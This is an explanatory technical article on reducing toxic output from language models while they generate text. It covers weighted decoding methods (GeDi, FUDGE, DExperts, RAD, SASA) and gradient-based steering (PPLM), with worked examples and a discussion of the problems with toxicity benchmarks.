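# Weighted decoding and gradient-based steering for suppressing unsafe text in language models

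## What does suppressing unsafe text mean, and how is it measured?

Weighted decoding and gradient-based steering are two ways of making a language model less likely to produce unsafe text while leaving the model unchanged. A language model is a program that continues a given text by computing how likely each possible next piece of text is. Developers train such models on very large collections of writing, mostly from the web, and the models reproduce the insults, slurs and threats they contain. Developers can train a model further on cleaner text, but that takes computing time, and they have to repeat it for each new model. Weighted decoding and gradient-based steering act only while the model is generating text.

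Most research comparing weighted decoding with gradient-based steering has used GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. It has looked at one kind of unsafe text, toxicity, which roughly means rude or abusive language.

### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. A sampling program then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next token.

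The rule for picking matters a good deal. Always taking the likeliest token (greedy decoding) sounds like the careful choice, yet Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that GPT-2 Large then ended up repeating a phrase in a loop in 74% of passages. Drawing at random from all the probabilities avoids the loops and produces incoherence, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together hold enough probability for one to turn up sooner or later. Three common settings lie in between:

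- Temperature divides every logit by a number τ before the softmax. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the likeliest tokens, and values above 1 spread it out.
- Top-k sampling keeps the k likeliest tokens and shares out all the probability among them.
- Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9. The set grows when many continuations are plausible and shrinks when only one or two are.

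These settings change how often toxic text appears, even though they were not designed for safety, so a fair comparison of two methods has to use the same settings for both.

The model computes the logits from its hidden states, the vectors (lists of numbers) that it produces while processing text. Transformers, the architecture of GPT-2 and most later models, keep some of these vectors in memory as "keys" and "values", through which earlier text influences later tokens. Altering the stored vectors therefore affects how the model computes every later token.

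Both methods also need an attribute model, which scores how strongly a text shows some property. It can be as simple as a list of swearwords, or it can be a classifier trained on labelled comments, a reward model that grades unfinished text, or a small language model trained on toxic writing.

### Two methods with one target

Weighted decoding changes the next-token probabilities after the base model (the model being controlled) computes them. It multiplies each probability by a weight or, equivalently, adds a bias to each logit, since the softmax turns addition into multiplication. Tokens that the attribute model links to toxic text get low weights, and a weight of zero bans a token. The method needs access only to the base model's logits.

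Gradient-based steering intervenes earlier, in the hidden states from which the logits are computed. The attribute model scores the text in progress, and the gradient of that score gives the direction in which a small change to the hidden states would raise it fastest. The program moves the hidden states a few steps in that direction and recomputes the logits before sampling a token. Some versions instead move the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens of the prompt. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example of gradient-based steering, PPLM, which shifts the stored keys and values in 3 to 10 steps for each new token.

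Dathathri and colleagues wrote down the target that both families share:

p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)

Here x is a whole text and a is the wanted property, such as being non-toxic. The base model supplies p(x), the probability of the text, and the attribute model supplies p(a|x), the probability that the text has the property. The formula is Bayes' rule without its denominator p(a), which is the same for every text and so only rescales the results. Suppose only three continuations are possible, with base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the attribute model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 of being non-toxic. The products are 0.45, 0.03 and 0.18, which become 0.68, 0.05 and 0.27 when divided by their sum. The second continuation falls from 0.3 to 0.05, while the other two, which have equal ratings, keep the same ratio to each other. This target is appealing because it suppresses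 toxic text and otherwise preserves the base model's relative probabilities.

*From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey by Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), adds an exponent β, the control strength, to give p(x) · p(a|x)^β. At β = 0 the base model is unchanged, and at β = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule. With β = 2 the second continuation in the example drops from about 5% to about 0.5%. Any value other than 1 departs from strict conditioning on the property, as Yang and Klein (2021) acknowledge of their own weighted decoding method in *FUDGE*. Higher values are still common in practice because attribute models make mistakes, and a larger β compensates for some of them.

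Nobody can compute the target directly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 continuations of twenty tokens, far too many to score. One could sample texts from the base model and discard those without the property, but Yang and Klein point out that this can be very inefficient, and it is least efficient when few samples have the property. Weighted decoding approximates the target one token at a time. It uses a factorisation that Yang and Klein spell out, in which the probability of the next token given the property is proportional to its ordinary probability times the probability that the property will hold, given the text up to and including that token. The second factor is hard to estimate because the attribute model has to predict the property from an unfinished sentence. Gradient-based steering approximates the target by shifting the model's hidden states towards higher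 p(a|x) while keeping the text probable under p(x).

### Prompts and toxicity scores

The standard test material is RealToxicityPrompts (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of about 100,000 sentence openings. They took sentences from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, scored each for toxicity, and drew 25,000 from each of four equal ranges of the score. This deliberately over-represents toxic sentences, which are rare online. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about twelve tokens long, as the prompt. Scored separately, 21,744 prompts were toxic and 77,272 were non-toxic. In a typical experiment, a model continues each prompt by up to 20 tokens, and software scores only the continuation. Many studies use only non-toxic prompts, because the worry is that users will get abuse without asking for it. GPT-2 produced at least one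 toxic continuation in 25 attempts for about half of the non-toxic prompts.

The scores come from the Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It scores a short text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to drive people out of a discussion. Researchers conventionally count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher. Gehman and colleagues checked the scores against their own judgement and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents and 80% on 100 texts by GPT-2, which is the relevant figure for judging control methods.

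Gehman and colleagues interpret a score of 0.5 as a 50% chance that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw calibrates the scores as probabilities. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw calibrated them on a set that was half toxic, which resembles no real body of text. If only 5% of the texts in a collection are toxic and the calibration otherwise holds, a text scoring 0.5 has a 5% chance of being toxic, and one scoring 0.9 has a chance of about 32%. The 0.5 threshold is a convention for comparing methods and a poor estimate of how much harm a reader would encounter.

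### Measures of toxicity, fluency and diversity

Three measures summarise the scores. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among k continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts, so it describes the worst case. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the k continuations scores 0.5 or more. Gehman and colleagues introduced both, with k = 25. Toxic fraction is the share of all continuations that count as toxic. If five continuations of one prompt score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the maximum is 0.7, the prompt counts towards toxicity probability, and the toxic fraction is one in five.

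A program that printed only "the the the" would score very well on all three measures, so studies also check whether control makes the text worse in other ways. The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which is higher when a reference language model predicts the text less well. A perplexity of 10 means that the reference model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower values are treated as better, but repetitive text can score very low and good writing can score high. Holtzman and colleagues measured 12.4 for human text and 1.5 for the looping output of greedy decoding. Yang and Klein's reference model gave lines from Shakespeare's sonnets a perplexity of 334, against 44 for GPT-2's attempts at completing them. Scores also depend on the reference model. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias,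 2026) reports perplexities for text from Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Llama's text had the lower perplexity (3.54 against 4.28) when a larger model from the same family scored each, but the higher (4.46 against 4.09) when one Qwen model scored both. Perplexity is therefore useful mainly for comparing versions of one base model under one reference model. Some studies also collect human ratings of fluency.

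Diversity has a simpler measure called distinct-n, which is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the length of the text. A method that avoids toxicity by repeating a few safe phrases scores low. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) computes distinct-n over the 25 continuations of each prompt, while Dathathri and colleagues pool all samples for a task, so the two papers' values are not comparable either.

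### More draws mean more toxicity

Toxicity probability depends heavily on k. If each continuation independently has a 3% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation among k is 1 − 0.97^k, so the same model has a toxicity probability of 26% with 10 continuations and 53% with 25. Expected maximum toxicity also rises with k. When Gehman and colleagues let GPT-2 write without a prompt, it was 0.44 over 25 draws and 0.65 over 100.

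This has affected published comparisons. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations per prompt from most methods but only 10 from PPLM, because it takes more computation, and this makes PPLM look safer by comparison. No formula can correct the published averages, because prompts differ in how risky they are. If half the prompts had a 6% risk per draw and the other half had none, the average risk would still be 3%, but toxicity probability would be 23% over 10 draws and 39% over 25.

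Results also depend on sampling settings. On the 1,199 hardest prompts in the dataset, Saglam and Kalogerias found that GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation for 64% of prompts with three draws per prompt at temperature 0.1, and for 99% with 25 draws at temperature 1. They call this measure "toxic rate", which is easily confused with toxic fraction.

### The scores change over time

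Jigsaw retrained the Perspective models over the years, often without notice. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, and the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The number of original sentences scoring 0.75 or above fell from 25,000 to about 5,000. They also rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd on toxic fraction.

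UDDIA, a detoxification method, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, but the same text scored 23.6% when it was rescored only months later. A new method scored in 2023 and compared with the published figure would have had an unearned advantage of almost ten points. Scores from different years are therefore not comparable, even when the dataset, base model and measure are identical. Pozzobon and colleagues advise rescoring every text in a comparison, including the prompts, and treating old scores as unusable where the text is not available.

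That advice will soon be impossible to follow. Perspective is still running as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives its last day as 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests after February 2026 and offers no help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which preserves a baseline but doesn't provide scores for new text. They find no full replacement. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on data that Jigsaw released and inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service can change without notice, as Perspective did. Llama Guard, an open model, classifies text according to a written policy, so its results depend on who writes the policy.

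Hartmann and colleagues also describe this research as circular, because Perspective supplied labels for training control methods and then graded the results. They cite DExperts, the weighted decoding method of Liu and colleagues, as an example. Liu and colleagues trained their toxic and non-toxic models on comments labelled by people, so the example overstates the problem. But those comments came from a Jigsaw competition, as did the training data for PPLM's toxicity classifier. Both methods have therefore learned something close to Perspective's notion of toxicity, and human readers might see smaller gains than Perspective measures.

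### Toxicity is one kind of unsafe text

Polite instructions for making a weapon are unsafe but not toxic under Jigsaw's definition. Hate speech only partly overlaps with toxicity, since it can attack people for characteristics such as religion or ethnicity in courteous language. Perspective also scores each text without its context, so a quoted insult gets the same score as a real one. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it processes only the first 501 characters, which is enough for a twenty-token continuation but not for a long chat answer. OpenAI's moderation service sorts content into thirteen categories, which suggests how much a single toxicity score leaves out. Classifiers also flag harmless text, particularly in minority dialects.

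"Success rate" also means different things in different papers. In their topic control experiment, Dathathri and colleagues counted a sample as a success if human annotators judged it to be on the requested topic, and the strongest version of PPLM succeeded 52% of the time. In their poetry experiment, Yang and Klein counted a line as a success if a rule-based program accepted its metre, rhyme and sentence ending. Their method passed 44% of the time, and Shakespeare's lines passed 45%.

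## How does weighted decoding work?

For each token, weighted decoding usually keeps only the base model's most likely candidates, scores them with the attribute model, adjusts their probabilities according to the scores, and samples one. Versions of the method differ mainly in the source of the score, which can be anything from a list of banned words to a measurement of the base model's hidden states.

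Suppose the text so far is "After the argument he" and the only candidates for the next word are "left", "shouted" and "hit". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the attribute model gives them safety scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying each probability by its safety score gives 0.45, 0.15 and 0.02, which add up to 0.62, and dividing by 0.62 gives the new probabilities. The last column of the table uses a control strength of 3, which cubes the safety scores.

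| Token | Base probability | Safety score | After multiplying by the score | After multiplying by its cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| shouted | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| hit | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.0005 |

Cubing the scores nearly removes "hit". It also cuts "shouted" by more than two thirds, although a score of 0.5 means half of its continuations would have been safe.

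### Word filters

The simplest version of weighted decoding requires no training. It bans certain tokens by setting their probabilities to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities proportionally so that they sum to one.

Many banned words span several tokens, so Gehman and colleagues converted each word on a public list of profanity and slurs into its token sequence. During generation, they set the logit of any token that would complete such a sequence to minus infinity, giving it a probability of zero after the softmax. The filter therefore acts only on the last token of a word, when the text already contains the beginning. The base model then has to continue from a fragment that may have no other natural ending, which may be one reason filters make text less fluent. When Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a filter of 403 words to their own method in *Large Language Models Can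 Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7.

A list also misses any spelling its compilers did not think of. In one of Gehman and colleagues' samples, GPT-3 wrote a common insult with dollar signs in place of two letters, as people do online to get past filters. A longer list could include such spellings, but it still could not catch a threat made of ordinary words.

### Vocabulary shift

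A softer version gives every token in the vocabulary its own fixed bias. If z(v) is the base model's logit for token v, the new logit is

z(v) + β · b(v)

where b(v) is positive for tokens typical of non-toxic text and negative for the rest, and β is the control strength. Gehman and colleagues used β = 3, at which a token with a bias of −1 keeps exp(−3), or about 5%, of its former weight.

The biases were learned from two sets of about 150,000 web documents each, the most toxic 2% and the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText. Training kept GPT-2 frozen and adjusted only two biases per token, one for each set, so that GPT-2's logits plus the matching biases predicted the documents in that set as well as possible. The biases total roughly 100,000 parameters, compared with 124 million in the smallest GPT-2.

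Because b(v) is the same in every sentence, it can't account for context. Liu and colleagues give the example "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", where the next word "her" can lead to a description of violence. No bias can suppress "her" here without also suppressing it in "he thanked her". Nor can the biases account for word order. "Kill the pain, not the patient" and "Kill the patient, not the pain" have the same total bias because they contain the same words. In one of Gehman and colleagues' samples, GPT-2 with vocabulary shift still ended a sentence with "time for both of them to be stabbed!", which scored 0.61 for toxicity. A larger bias against "stabbed" would have prevented this, but it would also have removed the word from news reports and first-aid advice.

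### GeDi

A useful score has to depend on the text before the token. Appending each candidate to that text and running a classifier on the result would take about 50,000 runs for every token generated with GPT-2's vocabulary. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2021) scores the whole vocabulary in two runs.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, a model with 345 million parameters, on labelled texts, each with a control code in front that named its class. The result is a class-conditional language model, which predicts the next token differently depending on the code. At each step the program runs it once with the code for the wanted class and once with the code for the unwanted one. Bayes' rule then turns the two predictions into a classification. If the classes are equally common in training,

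P(safe | text) = P(text | safe) / (P(text | safe) + P(text | toxic))

where "text" includes the candidate token. The program multiplies the base probability by P(safe | text)^ω, with ω above 1 for stronger control.

Krause and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on film reviews, which scores the sentiment of possible next words after "The party was". The word "amazing" has a probability of 0.09 under the positive code and 0.01 under the negative one, so its score is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. "Cinematic" has a probability of 0.2 under both codes, which is far too high for a sentence about a party, but its score is a neutral 0.5. The comparison cancels what the two classes share, here the vocabulary of film reviews, and leaves the difference in sentiment. This lets a small model trained on one kind of text steer a larger model that writes another kind.

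The formula fails on long texts. P(text | safe) is a product of one probability per token, so small differences accumulate. If each of fifty polite tokens is 1.2 times as likely under the safe code as under the toxic one, the odds that the text is safe are 1.2^50, or about 9,100 to 1. Adding an insult that is nine times as likely under the toxic code lowers the odds to about 1,000 to 1, so the insult still scores 0.999. Every candidate for the next token scores near 1, and the weights have almost no effect on which one is chosen.

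Krause and colleagues fixed this by taking the t-th root of each product, where t is the number of tokens, so that the score reflects an average token. In the example, the insult now scores 0.53 and a neutral word 0.54, so separating them takes a large ω. The first version of *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) also used a learned scale factor that can widen such gaps. Krause and colleagues trained the class-conditional model partly as a classifier, because models trained only to predict text tend to classify less accurately. They found that this made the model better at classifying but worse at predicting text. They also removed low-scoring candidates entirely. These additions work in practice, but the resulting score is no longer the probability that Bayes' rule defines.

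### FUDGE

The attribute model has to score each candidate token by predicting how toxic the finished text will be. A classifier built to moderate finished comments would probably pass "He grabbed her", because the words insult nobody, but the text that tends to follow them is more dangerous. Weighted decoding cannot go back and delete earlier tokens, and by the time the text is recognisably toxic, the remaining candidates may all be bad.

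*GenARM* (2024) describes the drawbacks of two substitutes for such a forecast. A reward model built for complete texts can score the partial text directly, but its scores are inaccurate. Generating a full continuation for each candidate and scoring that instead takes a lot of computation. With 20 candidates and 20 tokens still to write, choosing a single token would mean generating about 400.

Yang and Klein train a classifier to make the forecast directly. Their method, FUDGE ("future discriminators for generation"), weights each candidate by the classifier's estimate of how likely the finished text is to have the wanted property. To train the classifier, they cut every labelled text after its first token, its second token and so on, and give each piece the label of the complete text. A toxic comment of twenty tokens becomes twenty training examples, all labelled toxic, including the one-word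 opening. The same openings also occur in harmless texts, so the classifier learns how often each one leads to a toxic text. If 40 of 100 training texts that begin "he grabbed her" turn out toxic, the classifier's best estimate for that opening is a 60% chance that the finished text will be safe.

Earlier weighted decoding, including the baseline that Dathathri and colleagues tested in 2019, scored whether the text so far had the desired property. Yang and Klein's FUDGE instead predicts whether the finished text will have it. In their topic experiment, the aim was to produce text about space, and the program had a list of space words. FUDGE favoured the phrase "mysterious ship", although "ship" was not on the list, because the phrase made a listed word such as "Earth" more likely to appear later.

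The classifier can be small, but it has to run on every candidate token, so Yang and Klein scored only the 200 most likely ones. They point out that the method can't guarantee the output will have the desired property, because of this shortcut and the classifier's errors. Both the classifier and GeDi's class-conditional model must use the same tokens as the base model.

A classifier's forecasts also depend on who wrote its training texts. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues proved in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) that, under certain technical conditions, FUDGE's training procedure leads towards the correct forecast if the base model wrote the training texts. Yang and Klein used such texts in their poetry experiment, training on 10 million samples from GPT-2. Most toxicity scorers learn from online comments instead, so they estimate how a commenter would have finished the sentence,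 which may differ from how the base model would.

### DExperts

DExperts, the method of Liu and colleagues, needs no classifier. It uses two further language models, an "expert" fine-tuned on non-toxic text and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic text. With z, z⁺ and z⁻ for the logits of the base model, expert and anti-expert, the new logits are

z + α · (z⁺ − z⁻)

and the equivalent statement in probabilities is

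new probability ∝ p(v) · (p⁺(v) / p⁻(v))^α

If the expert gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the anti-expert gives it 0.04, the ratio is one quarter, and setting α = 2 divides the token's weight by 16. If both models give a token the same probability, its weight doesn't change.

The ratio is closely related to GeDi's score. By Bayes' rule, p⁺(v) / p⁻(v) is the factor by which token v changes the odds that the text is non-toxic. GeDi multiplies these factors over the whole text and converts the product into a probability, which is why its score saturates. DExperts uses only the factor for the newest token, so fifty polite tokens before an insult do not weaken its response.

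Ratios are unreliable for rare tokens, however. If the expert gives an irrelevant token a probability of one in a million and the anti-expert gives it one in a billion, the ratio is 1,000, and α = 2 multiplies the token's weight by a million. Liu and colleagues avoid this by keeping only the base model's top-k or nucleus candidates before applying the other two models, so a large ratio cannot make an unlikely token likely. This also excludes any safe word outside the shortlist. If a prompt leads the base model to shortlist only offensive words, DExperts has to choose among them. FUDGE has the same limitation with its 200 candidates.

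Liu and colleagues trained DExperts on 160,000 toxic comments and 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. With only 650 comments and about three minutes of fine-tuning on one graphics processor, DExperts already reduced toxicity to about the level that GeDi reached. When the researchers replaced the expert with the base model, toxicity still fell, but the text became less fluent and less varied. Both fine-tuned models write like online commenters, so subtracting one from the other cancels that style, as GeDi's comparison cancels the vocabulary of film reviews. Without the expert, the subtraction penalises comment-like writing in general along with the toxicity.

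### RAD

Reward-augmented decoding, or RAD, goes back to a separate scoring model and adds its output straight to the logits. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, take the k likeliest tokens, append each to the text, and have a reward model score the results between 0 and 1. The new probabilities are

softmax(z(v) + β · r(v))

where r(v) is the reward. This is the same as multiplying each probability by exp(β · r(v)).

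The reward model is GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned on two million comments that people had rated for toxicity. As in FUDGE, it learns to predict the finished text's rating from every prefix. However, Deng and Raffel give less weight to errors early in the text, where the rating is hardest to predict. In a text of four tokens, the errors get weights of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Because the model processes text from left to right, it can store its calculations for earlier tokens and process only the new token for each candidate. Time and memory still grow in proportion to k.

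Only differences in reward matter, because the softmax cancels anything that all candidates share. At β = 10, the probability of a token with a reward of 0.9 is multiplied by 2.7 relative to that of a token with a reward of 0.8. At β = 100 the factor is about 22,000, so a small error in the reward can decide which token appears. Ko and colleagues ran RAD with β from 10 to 500.

### Why the weights are exponential

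Deng and Raffel adopted the exponential form without deriving it, but it is the exact solution to a reasonable problem. Suppose we want the next token to make the finished text as safe as possible while keeping the probabilities close to those of the base model. Mudgal and colleagues define the value V(v) of a token as the expected reward of the finished text if v comes next and the base model writes the rest. If the reward is 1 for a safe text and 0 for an unsafe one, V(v) is the probability that the text will end up safe. We then look for new probabilities q(v) that maximise

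Σ q(v) · V(v) − (1/λ) · Σ q(v) · log(q(v) / p(v))

The first sum is the expected safety. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when q equals p and grows as the two distributions diverge. The control strength λ sets the weight of expected safety relative to the KL divergence, so a large λ allows larger departures from the base model.

The solution takes three steps, which Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, set out for a closely related problem. The probabilities q(v) have to add up to one, so we subtract a term μ · (Σ q(v) − 1), where μ is a Lagrange multiplier, a constant that enforces the condition. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each q(v) is zero:

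V(v) − (1/λ) · (log(q(v) / p(v)) + 1) − μ = 0

Rearranging gives

log(q(v) / p(v)) = λ · V(v) − (1 + λμ)

The bracket on the right is the same for every token, so after exponentiating it becomes a common factor, whose size follows from the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. This leaves

q(v) = p(v) · exp(λ · V(v)) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(v) · exp(λ · V(v)) over all tokens. The objective is concave, meaning that it has a single peak, so no other choice of probabilities does as well.

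With λ = 5, the probabilities of "left", "shouted" and "hit" in the example become 0.92, 0.07 and 0.007. Expected safety rises from 0.62 to 0.86, the KL divergence is 0.43, and the objective is 0.86 − 0.43/5 = 0.78. The objective for the unchanged base model is 0.62. Always choosing "left" gives the highest expected safety, 0.90, but its KL divergence of 0.69 lowers the objective to 0.76.

Einbinder and colleagues instead minimize the KL divergence while keeping expected safety above a chosen level. The weights have the same form, but λ now varies from token to token. It is zero wherever the base model already meets the level, which leaves safe passages unchanged, and elsewhere it is just large enough to meet it. They prove that if every step meets the level, the finished text also meets it on average. Their own method replaces the exponential with a threshold that deletes low-value tokens.

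Multiplying by a power of a safety score s, as GeDi does, fits the same pattern with log s as the value, since exp(λ · log s) = s^λ. Power weights depend on the ratio between two tokens' scores, whereas exponential weights, exp(λs), depend on the difference. If one token scores 0.9 and another 0.1, multiplying by the score favours the safer token by a factor of 9, and exponential weights with λ = 5 favour it by a factor of 55. After a hostile prompt, the scores might be 0.09 and 0.01. Multiplying by the score still favours the safer token by a factor of 9, but the exponential factor shrinks to 1.5. A fixed λ that is large enough for harmless prompts can therefore be weak for the prompts where control matters most.

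The formula is optimal for each token taken separately, but not necessarily for the whole text. Applying the same reasoning to whole texts gives each text a probability proportional to p(text) · exp(λ · reward), which is as impractical to compute as the Bayes' rule target. Working token by token avoids this computation but penalizes risky tokens more. If texts are again either safe or unsafe, the whole-text solution at λ = 5 would give "left", "shouted" and "hit" probabilities of 0.72, 0.24 and 0.03, close to the result of multiplying by the score. The token-by-token formula gives "shouted" and "hit" lower probabilities because V(v) is calculated as if the base model will write the rest of the text without control. In fact, control continues, so later tokens could still steer the sentence somewhere harmless.

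In practice, V(v) is unknown and a model has to estimate it. FUDGE trains a scorer on prefixes to do this. Mudgal and colleagues propose another method, which uses the rule that the value of a text so far must equal the average value after the next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. In the example, "After the argument he" must have a value of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.62. Training the scorer to satisfy this rule at every position, and to match the true reward at the end of each text, lets it learn from texts that the base model did not write.

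Exponential weights magnify errors in the estimates. Einbinder and colleagues show that if no estimate is off by more than η, the errors can shift at most tanh(λη/2) of the total probability from some tokens to others. For errors of up to 0.1, this limit is 24% at λ = 5 and 99% at λ = 50. These are worst cases, in which the errors all push in the most damaging direction, but they explain why strong control requires an accurate scorer.

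### SASA

The methods from GeDi to RAD all need at least one extra neural network. Ko and colleagues avoid this in SASA (self-disciplined autoregressive sampling), arguing that the base model's hidden states can already be used to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text. SASA needs access to those states, whereas the other methods need only the logits.

They ran the base model on about two million labelled comments and recorded, for each, the hidden state at the last token, which they call its embedding. Let μ₁ be the average embedding of the non-toxic comments, μ₂ that of the toxic ones, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how the embeddings spread around their averages. If both groups have bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same spread, the best boundary between them is a flat surface that passes through the midpoint b = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2 and is perpendicular to

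w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂)/2

These quantities are computed directly from averages, without gradual training. The labels are rough, however, because Ko and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if its rating was above zero, which put almost 600,000 comments in the toxic group.

During generation, the program appends each candidate to the text and computes the new embedding g. The candidate's margin is its signed distance from the boundary,

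m = wᵀ(g − b) / ‖w‖

which is positive on the non-toxic side and negative on the toxic side. A softmax converts the candidates' margins into positive numbers that add up to one, and the program adds β times these numbers to the logits. With twenty candidates the average number is only 0.05, so β has to be large for the weights to have much effect. As a shortcut, SASA scores only the tokens in the nucleus. Ko and colleagues show its effect on an abusive prompt that ends with "I wish you". The base model gave "die" a probability of 0.03, the word had the most negative margin of all the candidates, and SASA reduced its probability to 0.003.

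Ko and colleagues prove that their weights are the best possible compromise between a high margin and a small KL divergence, and remark that RAD uses the same formula without this justification. The proof is the derivation above with the scaled margin in place of V(v). It would hold for any score, so it does not show that the margin is a good one to use. Ko and colleagues placed the boundary using the embeddings of complete comments, but SASA applies it to unfinished sentences, whereas RAD's reward model learns to predict the finished text's score from every prefix. SASA can detect toxicity early only to the extent that the base model's hidden state after a prefix such as "he grabbed her" already resembles its state at the end of a toxic comment.

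## How does gradient-based steering work?

SASA uses the base model's hidden states to score candidate tokens without changing those states. Gradient-based steering moves the states along the gradient of the attribute score, so it doesn't have to score each candidate token.

Versions of the method differ mainly in what they adjust. PPLM adjusts the stored keys and values, and later versions adjust the last hidden state, the prompt embeddings, or a compressed form of a hidden state.

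### PPLM, one token at a time

In every layer, a transformer computes a key vector and a value vector for each token. To process a later token, it computes a query vector and compares it with the earlier keys. The comparison determines how much attention each earlier token gets, and the layer adds up the values in those proportions. *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (Madotto, Molino and Liu, 2019) explains that earlier text influences later tokens only through these keys and values, so they are all that PPLM can alter and carry forward. In GPT-2 Medium, the base model in the paper's experiments, the keys and values amount to about 49,000 numbers per token.

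Suppose the text so far is "After the argument he". PPLM produces the next token in five steps:

1. The base model processes "he" together with the stored keys and values of the earlier tokens, and computes probabilities for the next token (the forward pass).
2. The attribute model computes log p(a|x), here the log-probability that the text is non-toxic.
3. Backpropagation, the procedure that also drives the training of neural networks, works back through the layers and gives the gradient of this score with respect to every stored number (the backward pass).
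4. The program moves the keys and values a small step along the gradient, then returns to step 1. It makes 3 to 10 such updates.
5. The base model processes "he" once more with the final keys and values, and the program samples a token from the new probabilities.

With H for the stored keys and values and ΔH for the total change to them, which starts at zero for each new token, the update in step 4 is

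ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

Here α is the step size and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. The exponent γ controls how much the gradient's length affects the length of the step. At γ = 0, a steeper gradient produces a longer step, and at γ = 1 every step has length α. The program computes ‖g‖ separately for each layer, so the keys and values in layers with small gradients change too. For detoxification, Dathathri and colleagues used ten updates with α = 0.02 and γ = 1, so the keys and values of a layer could move by at most 0.2 per new token.

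The toxicity classifier averages the base model's hidden states over the text and applies a single layer of weights. For GPT-2 Medium, this layer has only 1,025 parameters per class. The classifier can be this small because it relies mostly on the base model's existing representation of the text.

The score in step 2 must account for the next token, which has not been generated yet. PPLM feeds the base model an average of the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. If "left", "shouted" and "hit" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the input is 0.5 times the embedding of "left", plus 0.3 times the embedding of "shouted", plus 0.2 times the embedding of "hit". This mixture corresponds to no real word, so the score is only approximate, but it changes smoothly as the probabilities change and therefore has a gradient. Scoring a sampled token would not provide a gradient, because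 switching from one token to another is a jump.

PPLM's classifier evaluates text only one token ahead and, unlike FUDGE, does not predict how the finished text will turn out. PPLM therefore shares SASA's weakness with openings that become toxic only later.

### A worked example

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, h = (1, 0), and there are three candidate tokens. Each token has an output vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector and h (the sum of the products of their matching numbers).

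The classifier computes s = 0.6 · h₁ + 0.8 · h₂ and converts it into a probability, P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). At h = (1, 0), s is 0.6 and P(safe) is 0.65. The gradient of log P(safe) is

(1 − 0.65) · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.21, 0.28)

The gradient's length is 0.35, and with γ = 1 the program divides the gradient by that length to get (0.6, 0.8). The step size is 0.5, much larger than PPLM's, so that one step has a visible effect. The step moves the state to (1.3, 0.4) and raises P(safe) to 0.75.

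| Token | Output vector | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | (0.92, 1) | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.70 |
| shouted | (0.41, −0.5) | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| hit | (0, −1) | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.10 |

The classifier scored only the state, but the probabilities of all three words changed. Each token's logit changes according to how well its output vector aligns with the step. The probability of "shouted" falls by a third, although its logit barely changes, because "left" now has a larger share of the total probability.

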